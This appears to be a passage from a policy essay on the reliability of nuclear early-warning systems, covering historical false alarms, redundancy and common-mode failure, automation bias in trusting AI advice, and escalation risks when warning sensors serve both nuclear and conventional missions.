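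The main competing goal is a joint command network, which the Pentagon calls Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. It is meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons from every military service. The Air Force's share alone includes more than 55 programs and $21.5 billion in procurement. Hays and Mineiro think modern command systems are so closely integrated that NC3 will have to be part of this network. They also warn that a mix of commercial, allied and government satellites, though clearly useful for most missions, is "not necessarily optimal for NC3".

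Warning data will reach this wider network partly through the Space Data Network. *A Closer Look at the USSF's Space Data Network Backbone* (Host, 2026) reports that the network's Backbone will be a low-orbit constellation with fast laser links and will serve Golden Dome and other weapon systems. SpaceX is building the satellites. Viasat, another commercial satellite company, has received a first order worth $115 million for the center that will run the network, according to *Pentagon launching mission operations center for Space Data Network* (Harper, 2026).

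The table shows what each program offers the others and what it needs in return.

| Program | What it offers | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and tracking satellites | Launch warnings and missile tracks | Relays to carry the data, and money to replace satellites |
| Space Data Network | Fast links between satellites, ground stations and weapons | Compatible connections to the tracking satellites |
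| Golden Dome | Money and political support for tracking satellites | Tracks accurate and fast enough to guide interceptors |
| Joint command network | Access to sensors and commanders in all the services | Warnings and tracks in a form that other systems can read |

The connections are incomplete. In October 2026, *Space Force laying groundwork to connect future satellite 'enclaves'* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Space Force was still preparing to join separate groups of satellites, which it calls enclaves. The next month, *Pentagon Taps Viasat for $450 Million Golden Dome Data Relay Operations Center* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarizing reporting by Breaking Defense, described important Space Force satellites as unable to communicate with one another. The likely remedy is 12 or 13 extra satellites, costing roughly $1 billion, to translate between the Backbone and the Pentagon's other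 communications and missile-tracking satellites.

If missile tracks had to pass through those translators, the two networks could not connect without a dozen satellites. An attacker might then disrupt missile defense by disabling a few of them, which is the weakness that large constellations were supposed to remove. Tracks could still reach the ground directly, so nuclear warning would not have to depend on the translators unless planners gave up the other routes.

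Nuclear warning would survive the loss of the Space Data Network today, because SBIRS and the ground radars don't need it. Financial dependence is more immediate. The Space Force bought 36 tracking satellites in July 2026 as part of Golden Dome, and Ainsworth presented the new warning constellations to Congress as direct support for the program. Waterman (2026) reported in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* that the program's close association with President Trump, partisan disputes and an expected price of $1 trillion could end it when he leaves office. A later government could keep the satellites and drop the interceptors, but it would need a new justification and a new budget for the satellites, which have to be replaced every few years.

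### Does a large constellation reduce dependence?

The main counterargument is that a large satellite constellation makes the United States less dependent, because no single satellite matters much. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, has asked how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command and control were spread across 400 of them.

Suppose each satellite has a 5 percent chance of failing during a crisis, independently of the others. A constellation of six that needs all six has about a 26 percent chance of being left with too few. For a constellation of 100 that needs any 80, the chance is about one in 50 million. If there is also a 1 percent chance of a shared fault, such as a software error, that disables every satellite in a constellation, the risk rises to about 27 percent for the small constellation and 1 percent for the large one.

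The large constellation is still much safer, but almost all of its remaining risk comes from the shared fault, and another hundred satellites would not reduce that risk. Saltzman's argument is right about attacks on individual satellites, but it doesn't cover how much the satellites have in common.

Nine main contractors are building the first three batches of the low-orbit network, including the experimental one, but their satellites appear to have a good deal in common. Some of the contractors share suppliers, and several use the same company's infrared sensors and the same software for separating missiles from background clutter. GAO mentions this as an advantage, because lessons from the demonstration satellites will apply to later ones. But if the software wrongly discarded a dim glider as clutter, satellites from several manufacturers might all miss it.

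Common parts and standards help the satellites work as one network, but they also spread any flaw in those parts. Using different suppliers would reduce that risk but make the network harder to connect. SpaceX and York used the same terminals for their link, and General Dynamics has struggled to join ground systems from different companies.

The military cannot keep old equipment forever, either. Its program for satellite terminals that can survive a nuclear war fell more than a decade behind schedule, which Hays and Mineiro see as a sign of how low a priority nuclear command was after the Cold War. Existing equipment keeps aging during such delays. The first geosynchronous SBIRS satellite, launched in 2011, has already passed the 14 years that GAO gives as the average expected life in that orbit. It may last much longer, as the Defense Support Program satellites did, but the United States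 will eventually have to replace it, whether or not the low-orbit network is ready.

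## Does more complex warning mean fewer false alarms or more?

Extra sensors give warning crews more ways to check an alarm. They also add computers, data links and software, any of which can produce a false alarm. Researchers who study accidents have disagreed since the 1980s about which effect tends to be larger.

### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant accident. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, as he used the term, parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't quickly see. In a tightly coupled system, one part's failure spreads to others too fast for people to intervene. A university is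 complex but loosely coupled, since a mistake in one department rarely spreads quickly to another. When a system has both features, small faults combine in unforeseen ways before anyone has time to work out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system is built, not because they happen often.

A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, took a more hopeful view. They studied organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. They attributed this record to leaders who put safety first, constant training, backups that check one another, and junior staff who have the authority to stop an operation.

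In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the records of US nuclear forces to compare the two theories and concluded that Perrow's fitted better. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes a passage in which he writes that the military did better "than we should have reasonably expected" and blames the "inherent limits of organizational safety", rather than incompetence, for the problems he found.

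Sagan also argued that backups can make a system less safe. His paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* is about guards at nuclear facilities, but the reasoning carries over to sensors. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three mechanisms:

- Common-mode error, or common-cause failure: one fault defeats several backups at once.
- Social shirking: each person takes less care because someone else is also checking.
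- Overcompensation: people who feel safer take bigger risks.

In missile warning, a satellite crew might report a doubtful track because it assumes the radar crew will catch any mistake. A government could overcompensate by adopting a policy of launch under attack because it trusted its two kinds of sensor.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that extra guards bring no substantial benefit. The same is true of sensors, so whether a backup helps depends on the kind of backup and the kind of fault.

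### Seven conferences a day

False indications of attack were routine in the US system by 1980. That year, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated a series of alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), gives the best official count and describes three levels of emergency conference, each with more senior people than the last.

| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
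|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers at the command posts | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers at the command posts | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 | 0 |

Crews held almost seven routine conferences a day and one about a possible threat roughly every four days. Some began when a satellite detected heat from something other than a missile, and others began after crews changed a sensor's setup.

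These figures seem to support the hopeful theory. Crews dismissed nearly all the possible threats at the lowest level, and none reached the president. The four threat assessment conferences are more troubling. Two began with real objects: a spent rocket body falling out of orbit, and a missile that took an unusual path, one of four launched by submarine in a Soviet training exercise. The other two originated in NORAD's computers.

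### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, displays at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion. NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators had been unable to reproduce the fault after four months. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

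*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that officials ended the alarm by checking the raw data from the warning satellites, which showed no launches. Another sensor would have added little, because the existing ones were working and had detected nothing. The error arose in a later part of the system, and officials found it because they could still see the satellite data separately.

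The system was already complicated. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) counted 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had required NORAD to use standard military computers that were not built for instant processing, so programmers had to write more complex software to compensate. After the alarm, NORAD spent $16 million on a separate test center so that nobody would need to run simulated attacks on the live system.

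The next serious alarm came at 2:26 a.m. in Washington on June 3, 1980. The display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Soon the Pentagon's display also showed an attack, but a different one. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off before the alert ended.

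Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a machine that formatted NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. The chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff couldn't see the error because they had no display of what the machine was sending.

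The event fits Perrow's theory closely. A safety check on the communications lines made it possible for a failed chip to cause a false warning of nuclear attack, and apparently nobody had foreseen the combination.

Officers at the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to each post, and those data showed no attack. The numbers on the displays followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and they differed from post to post. As in 1979, the separate route for the data mattered more than the number of sensors. Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack reappeared, and bomber crews started their engines again.

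During these months, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was about to call the president when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980. June seems more likely because the alarm came shortly before 3 a.m. and 2,200 looks like a number the faulty chip would have produced.

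Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war and that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people caught the machine's error. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter much the same, but warned that some other malfunction might cause another false alert.

Sagan was less reassured, noting that the alarms could have gone much worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if relations had been very tense. A coincidence with missile tests was plausible, since the Soviet training launches had taken place only eleven weeks before the chip failed, and on the day of those launches the direct data would have shown real missiles in flight. The senators worried that crews hunting for a fault might not recognize a real attack if it followed the false data.

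NORAD added error checks, a display of its outgoing messages and a different format for test messages. Under most conditions, the duty officer at the Strategic Air Command now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before alerting the crews. These were sensible repairs for known faults, but *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of GAO's testimony four years later, notes that false events had continued even though NORAD now had backup systems.

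### The alarms of 1983 and 1995

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from new Soviet infrared satellites. The Soviet Union had added the satellites to its command system that year, hoping to extend its warning time from 15 minutes to perhaps 30. The system reported one launch from the United States, then others, up to five.

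Forden and colleagues think sunlight caused the alarm. The Soviet satellites viewed the US missile fields from the side, near the edge of the Earth. Engineers had chosen this angle to prevent false alarms, because rockets appeared against dark space and the long path through the air absorbed most of the sunlight that clouds reflected. That night, however, the sun, the missile field in Montana and the satellite Cosmos 1382 were in line. High clouds, above most of the absorbing air, probably reflected bright sunlight to the satellite. If so, the viewing angle led to a very serious false alarm.

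Petrov decided that the warning was false because nobody would start a war with only five missiles. An article in the AI Incident Database adds that, by his account, ground radars also showed no attack. It isn't clear how much depended on him. The system may have sent the warnings to the General Staff automatically, and officers there seem to have called him for more information.

Another sensor would have helped a lot here if it had been watching from a different position. A second satellite close to the first would have seen the same reflection. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in geosynchronous orbit as a backup, so that at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections. Radar could also settle the matter, but only after enough time had passed for any real missiles to rise above its horizon.

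In the last of the four cases, on January 25, 1995, the radar gave the false warning. American and Norwegian scientists had launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from an island off Norway to study the Northern Lights. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice doesn't seem to have reached the radar crews.

Forden and colleagues compared the rocket's flight with that of a US Trident submarine-launched missile. When the rocket came into the radar's view, its burned-out third stage was trailing behind it, much as a Trident's first stage would. The fourth stage burned at about the height and speed of a Trident's second, and the nose cone came off at a similar point. The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from the US silos would take to Moscow. A single Trident there could have been an attempt to blind the radars before a larger attack.

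President Boris Yeltsin took part in judging the alarm. Russian satellites monitoring the US missile fields detected no launches, which probably reassured Moscow. But the satellites couldn't detect Trident missiles launched from the Atlantic or Pacific, which may explain why Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. A second type of sensor appears to have helped, and wider coverage of the oceans would have helped more. Russia has never released the official details. Some Western analysts called the incident a possible failure of Russian command, and Russian experts answered that their system had worked. Both views have some merit, since the radars misidentified the rocket but the leaders didn't launch.

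The Soviet and Russian alarms came from misreading real light and a real rocket, errors that a sensor with a different view could correct. More sensors would have done little about the two American alarms, which came from the equipment that handled the data.

### How much is one alarm worth?

How far a commander should believe an alarm depends on how rare attacks are, as well as on how good the sensor is. Bayes' rule combines the two:

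odds of attack after the alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of an alarm if there isn't)

As a hypothetical example, suppose that an attack is under way in one of every million situations, and that a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm one time in 10,000 when there is no attack. In 100 million situations, there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms, or about 1 percent, would be real, even though the sensor is very good.

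Suppose we add a second sensor, which also detects 99 percent of attacks but gives false alarms one time in 100. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it will confirm 98 of the 99 detected attacks and only 100 of the 10,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm from both is real then rises to about 50 percent.

But if the two sensors share some software, and the second gives a false alarm half the time the first does, it will confirm 5,000 of the false alarms. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is then only about 2 percent. The table also covers a crisis, when the chance of attack before any alarm might be one in 1,000.

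| What the commander sees | Chance of attack in peacetime | Chance of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% | 91% |
| An alarm that an independent second sensor confirms | 50% | 99.9% |
| An alarm that a second sensor with shared errors confirms | 2% | 95% |
| An alarm, but an independent second sensor detects nothing | 0.01% | 9% |

The same alarm from the same sensor means a 1 percent chance of attack in peacetime and a 91 percent chance in a crisis, if the crisis really has made an attack a thousand times more likely. If leaders have misjudged the crisis, they will also misjudge the alarm, however well the sensor works. This is a large part of why Sagan's question about tense relations matters.

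The last row resembles the historical cases, where crews or leaders had another source that showed no attack. In the crisis example, a second sensor that detects nothing lowers the estimated probability of an attack from 91 percent to 9 percent. This applies only if the sensor should have detected an attack by then. On Blair's launch schedule, a radar that detects nothing is weak evidence against an attack until the president is already deliberating.

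Petrov used a version of the same reasoning. He thought a report of exactly five missiles was much more likely to come from a faulty system than from a real American attack. His conclusion depended on his belief that the United States would start a war with a larger attack, so he would have been wrong if it had launched a limited one.

The third row is the main concern for fused data. A commander who sees a single track with a high confidence score can't tell whether the sources behind it were independent. In 1980, officers could compare NORAD's processed data with the direct feeds. Without those feeds, they would have lost their best clue that the alarm was false.

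The fusion software can't easily solve this by calculating a better score. A better score would require an estimate of how often the sensors err together, and such errors are too rare to measure well.

### Estimating the risk of war by false alarm

Several researchers have tried to estimate the probability of accidental nuclear war from the historical record. Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott, in *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986), treated false alarms as random events and asked how likely it was that an alarm during a crisis would remain unexplained for longer than leaders had to decide. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler published a more detailed model in 2013. It breaks the path to war into steps, such as a crisis, an alarm, and a leader who believes it and launches, and assigns each a rate or probability.

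A rough calculation shows how such models work. There were four threat assessment conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, or about 2.7 a year. If such alarms arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a 30-day crisis is about 20 percent. If crews take three minutes on average to explain an alarm, and the times follow an exponential distribution, about 10 percent of alarms would remain unexplained after seven minutes, the time the president has in Blair's schedule. The chance of at least one such alarm during the crisis would be about 2 percent, or nearly 8 percent if the president had only three minutes.

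Each of these steps is open to question. The alarm rate comes from computers that NORAD replaced long ago. The average of three minutes is invented. In a crisis, strain might make crews work faster or slower, and alarms might become more frequent as both sides move forces and turn up the sensitivity of their sensors. The hardest number to estimate is the chance that a leader would launch on an unexplained alarm. No leader ever has, so modelers have to rely on judgment.

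The models are still useful for comparing changes, though their estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war deserve much less confidence. In this example, cutting the decision time from seven minutes to three nearly quadruples the risk, and that ratio doesn't depend much on the alarm rate.

### Testing software for an attack that has never happened

Machine learning could remove some false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that it could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and detect odd readings from a faulty sensor. Comparing signatures might, in principle, have caught the reflections that caused the 1983 false alarm. Detecting odd readings is more relevant to the chip failure of 1980, although ordinary error-checking was enough to fix that problem. *Nuclear decisionmaking, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*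 (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022), a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study, concludes that combinations of new technologies could either improve or degrade a leader's ability to tell real alarms from false ones.

It would be hard to establish beforehand which of these would happen. If a program makes no errors in n independent trials, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that it gives fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 cases, engineers would need about 30,000 cases without one. To show fewer than one in a million, they would need about three million.

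Developers can test warning programs on a fair number of real launches. US sensors tracked more than 6,000 in 2025, and a program that recognized all of them would probably miss fewer than one in 2,000 launches of the same kind. But a large nuclear attack would differ from these launches. Hundreds of missiles might rise at once, including types no sensor had seen before, while parts of the warning system were failing. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that peacetime data differ from crisis data, so a program trained on other events could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear event.

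Engineers can simulate attacks, but only under conditions they think to include. The 1979 test data looked convincing on NORAD's displays because they matched what Americans expected a Soviet attack to look like. Probably no Soviet test before 1983 included high clouds over Montana lining up with the sun and a satellite near the equinox. In 2000, Forden and colleagues wrote that Russia had more than 15 years of experience with such natural phenomena, but it gained that experience while the system was already part of nuclear command.

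Nobody has tested machine learning or rule-based software in a real nuclear attack, and no warning crew has been through one. However, engineers can ask whether a written rule would still make sense in a new situation, which is much harder with a neural network. People can also use knowledge from outside their training, as Petrov did when he thought about how wars start. A network trained only on infrared tracks would have no such knowledge.

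### Would crews trust the machine too much?

The usual safeguard is to keep a person in charge of the assessment, but this works only if that person is willing to disagree with the software. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it, which is called automation bias. They can also reject a machine's advice when they should trust it, which is called algorithm aversion.

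Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they gave a first answer, received advice that was right or wrong at random, and could then change their answer. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI, described as thoroughly tested or as still in testing.

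People changed their answers 23 percent of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it and that more knowledge corrects this.

The participants may have had good reason to take advice and change their answers, though, because in practice they identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than guessing.

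A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured the mistakes themselves. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | West Point cadets | General public |
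|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Rejected correct advice from the AI | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |

After adjusting for skill in the practice rounds and other differences, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time when they received it, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets also paid more attention to testing, changing their answers almost twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested.

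This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, they volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and the two surveys were three years apart. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. In missile warning, such an error would mean missing an attack.

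Warning crews differ from the cadets in ways that could make them either less or more likely to accept a false alarm. They are specialists who work in teams, can call the sensor sites and know from experience that most alarms are false. But the cadets made their own judgment before seeing the advice and could look at the aircraft again, while an operator who receives a finished track may have no judgment of their own to compare it with. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate machines than with erratic ones, and good warning software would be right almost every time. The experiments make it plausible that training reduces automation bias, but their percentages can't predict how often a warning crew would accept a false report of an attack.

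Real accidents show that trained crews can trust automation too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn describe two incidents in 2003 in which US Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft and three people died. Relying on the automatic settings was established practice, so the organization had built a bias toward trusting automation into its procedures. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the US warship Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

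A strike in the 2026 war against Iran may be a more recent case of relying too heavily on AI, but the facts are disputed. On February 28, an attack on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Agahi, who cites it as an example of the danger of using AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven system the US military used for targeting, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

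Even if investigators eventually blame AI, choosing a building to bomb is a different task from deciding whether missiles are in flight. The allegation about outdated intelligence is the part most relevant to nuclear warning. An analyst who checks a program's answer against the same outdated record the program used is not checking it independently, and will probably repeat the program's mistake.

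## Does reliance on shared systems make nuclear escalation more likely?

The false alarms of 1979 to 1995 came from faults, sunlight and a research rocket. In a war, an enemy might also attack a warning system for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. Many warning satellites and radars now support conventional operations as well as nuclear ones, which analysts call entanglement. An enemy that attacks a shared satellite to win a conventional battle also damages its owner's ability to detect a nuclear attack.

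### How a sensor becomes a target

For much of the Cold War, an enemy had little to gain from attacking warning systems in a conventional war. *Surveillance, Situational Awareness, and Warning at the Conventional-Strategic Interface*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives two reasons. Destroying warning systems would not have hindered the other side's conventional forces, and it would have been a clear sign that a nuclear attack was coming.

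According to Hersman, Younis and colleagues in *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the US military used its early-warning satellites only to watch for nuclear missiles until the mid-1980s. Lower costs and greater flexibility then led the military to use them for conventional tasks too. It also gave up several communications systems reserved for nuclear orders and came to rely on satellites that carry both nuclear and conventional traffic.

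Nuclear and conventional systems were never completely separate during the Cold War, and Peczeli and Bahney (2021) point out that they sometimes shared sites. Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation*, which *Entanglement and Inadvertent Escalation* (Kroenig and Massa, 2021) lists among the most important works on the subject, was published in 1991. But warning sensors are now much more useful in a conventional war, and more kinds of conventional weapon can reach them.

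Better sensors and new missiles can both turn a warning system into a target. Acton writes in *For Better or for Worse* (2019) that only one of the large US missile-warning radars, at Fylingdales in England, was likely to help much in defending against conventional missiles. If Russia or China built conventional missiles with longer ranges, other radars would help stop them and become worth attacking.

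The United States could create the same problem for its adversaries. Early-warning satellites are probably the best existing way to detect the launch of a long-range glider. If the United States fielded conventional versions, Russian satellites that had been used only to warn of nuclear attack would begin to warn of conventional attacks too, and US commanders would have a reason to disable them.

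The new low-orbit tracking network is designed for both nuclear and conventional roles, so an enemy that wants its conventional missiles to get through has a reason to blind it.

### From a blinded satellite to a nuclear threat

James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, developed the best-known version of this argument. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), he argues that China and Russia would have strong incentives to strike US early-warning systems in a conventional war. Even a few strikes could undermine the US ability to monitor nuclear attacks.

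If China were firing conventional missiles at US bases in the western Pacific, it might disable a US satellite that detects the launches and alerts missile defenses. The same satellite would also detect nuclear missiles heading for the United States. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) suggest in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* that US leaders might therefore mistake the attack for an attempt to disable the country's defenses against a limited nuclear strike. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning".

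US leaders might also feel pressure to act even if they correctly judged that no nuclear attack was imminent. US strategy includes damage limitation, which means destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them and trying to intercept the rest. Finding mobile missiles takes excellent sensors and communications. If the enemy was destroying those systems, leaders might fear that they would soon lose the option of limiting damage. Acton calls this the "damage-limitation window". In a preface he added later, he says he doesn't expect such an operation to work against Russia or China. He argues that leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they might not understand how likely it is to fail.

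For Russia and China, the greater worry is losing their own nuclear forces. Russian warning radars also track objects in space, so the United States might strike the radars to protect its satellites. Russia could then fear that an attack on its missiles was next. If it had already lost its early-warning satellites, it might prepare its missiles to launch at very short notice. The pressure on a state to use its weapons first because it fears an attack is called crisis instability.

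Escalation would probably go through several intermediate steps. After losing a satellite, the United States might strike anti-satellite weapons deeper inside the enemy's territory than it had previously attacked, or make nuclear threats. China might move its mobile missiles out of their bases to protect them, and the United States might see this as preparation for a launch.

Cyber operations also cause confusion. A state that finds an intruder in its command network may be unable to tell whether the intruder is collecting information or preparing to disrupt the network, because the same access can be used for both.

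Acton bases his argument on incentives, military plans and the known uses of equipment. No two major nuclear powers have fought the kind of war he describes, so nobody can measure how often leaders would misread an attack.

Entanglement should also make an attack on a warning satellite less alarming in one respect. Suppose that in one conventional war out of 100, the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike, and that an enemy doing so has a 90 percent chance of attacking warning satellites first. If the satellites have only a nuclear role, an enemy with no nuclear plans might attack them 1 percent of the time. If they also help in the conventional war, it might do so 50 percent of the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

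| Satellites' role | Wars in which the enemy attacks them | Chance that an attack on them means a nuclear strike is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warning only | 2% | 48% |
| Nuclear warning and conventional war | 50% | 2% |

Sharing systems makes attacks on them far more common, but each attack becomes much weaker evidence of nuclear intent. A leader who understood this would have less reason to panic. The danger comes from leaders who still interpret such attacks as they would have in the Cold War. The attacks also reduce coverage, whatever the enemy's motive.

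Leaders would have other evidence of intent, such as intelligence about warheads, submarines and missile units, which is a good reason to doubt that one lost satellite would lead straight to a launch. But some of that evidence becomes harder to interpret in a conventional war, when a state may disperse its nuclear missiles only to protect them. Acton and colleagues add that people in China and Russia don't generally regard accidental escalation as a serious risk. Leaders who share that view may take fewer precautions in peacetime and be more likely to assume the worst in a war.

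### When better information steadies a crisis

Good warning usually makes a crisis safer, because leaders who can see that no attack is under way can wait. But some ways of getting information look like preparation for a first strike. Hersman and colleagues developed a framework for telling the difference during CSIS's two-year "On the Radar" study. They examined 28 technologies and held eight tabletop exercises in 2019 about crises with China or North Korea. According to CSIS, nearly 150 people took part.

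The framework has eight risk factors. The table defines each one and applies it to two examples, an infrared warning satellite and a drone that follows mobile missiles over enemy territory.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Warning satellite | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusive | Has to enter the enemy's territory or networks | No | Yes |
| Destructive | Disables or degrades enemy systems | No | No |
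| Clandestine | Depends on secrecy for much of its value | No | Possibly |
| Predictive | Helps to anticipate what the enemy will do | Very little | Yes |
| Preemptive | Makes it possible to stop an enemy action before it is complete | Only through missile defense | Yes |
| Action-enabling | Creates new military options | Some, by helping interceptors | Yes, by locating missiles to strike |
| Dual-use | Serves conventional and nuclear missions | Yes | Yes |
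| Vulnerable | The enemy can stop it from working | Yes | Yes |

A satellite that detects missiles only after launch is of little help in planning a first strike, but a drone that can find missiles on the ground could help plan one. The drone's owner might want it only for warning, but the other side would have good reason to fear an attack.

The risk of escalation also depends on the balance of forces. Hersman and colleagues argue that openness about nuclear forces tends to stabilize relations between great powers that could both retaliate after an attack. But a country with a small arsenal has more to fear from being watched. If North Korea believed that the United States could find and destroy its mobile missiles, it might treat any US surveillance aircraft overhead as part of an attack and feel pressure to use the missiles before losing them.

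The framework is a checklist that doesn't weight its factors, so it can't show whether an intrusive but robust sensor is safer than a distant but fragile one. It does help separate two problems. An early-warning satellite is a risk mainly because an enemy may want to destroy it, while software that tracks an enemy's mobile launchers is a risk mainly because of what its owner could do with the results. Adding satellites to a constellation would help with the first problem but could worsen the second if the new satellites provided better targeting data.

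Leaders can also be too cautious. Hersman and colleagues warn that leaders who fear provoking an enemy might reject useful sensors in a crisis. The resulting gaps in information could cause the miscalculation those leaders were trying to avoid.

### Drone attacks on Russian warning radars

In May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early-warning radar sites. The first was at Armavir in southern Russia, which has two large Voronezh-DM radars. Kimball dates the attack to May 22, and RFE/RL's *Satellite Photos Show Ukrainian Drone Strike Damaged Russian Radar Station* (2024) dates it to May 23. Satellite images showed damage to at least one of the radar buildings. The War Zone's *Strike on Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is a Big Deal* (2024) identified that building as the one facing southwest and said the attack appeared to be the first of its kind on a site linked to Russia's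 strategic defense.

The second target was a Voronezh-M radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan and about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-controlled territory. An official told RFE/RL that the drone had flown 1,800 km to hit it. Kimball reports no evidence of damage.

Ukraine may have had a conventional motive. The War Zone suggested that the Armavir radars could track ATACMS, the American ballistic missiles that Ukraine was firing at Russian forces. According to RFE/RL, the station covers Russian-occupied Crimea, the Balkans, the eastern Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf.

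The curve of the Earth gives a rough check on this explanation. The radar at Armavir is about 550 km from central Crimea and can see objects there only above about 24 km. A ballistic missile can climb that high, but low-flying aircraft and drones stay below the radar's horizon. The radar at Orsk can see an object 1,500 km away only above about 180 km, much higher than a missile with a range of 300 km, like ATACMS, would normally fly. The conventional explanation is therefore plausible for Armavir but weak for Orsk. Ukraine may have wanted to show how far its drones could fly or to put political pressure on Russia, but its motive is unclear from the public evidence.

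Russia had grounds for a more alarming interpretation. The radars are part of the system that warns it of nuclear attack, and damage at Armavir could weaken its radar coverage to the southwest. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have been preparing such an attack itself. But the United States has them and was arming Ukraine, so a suspicious Russian planner might have wondered whether the gap would help the United States carry out a nuclear strike.

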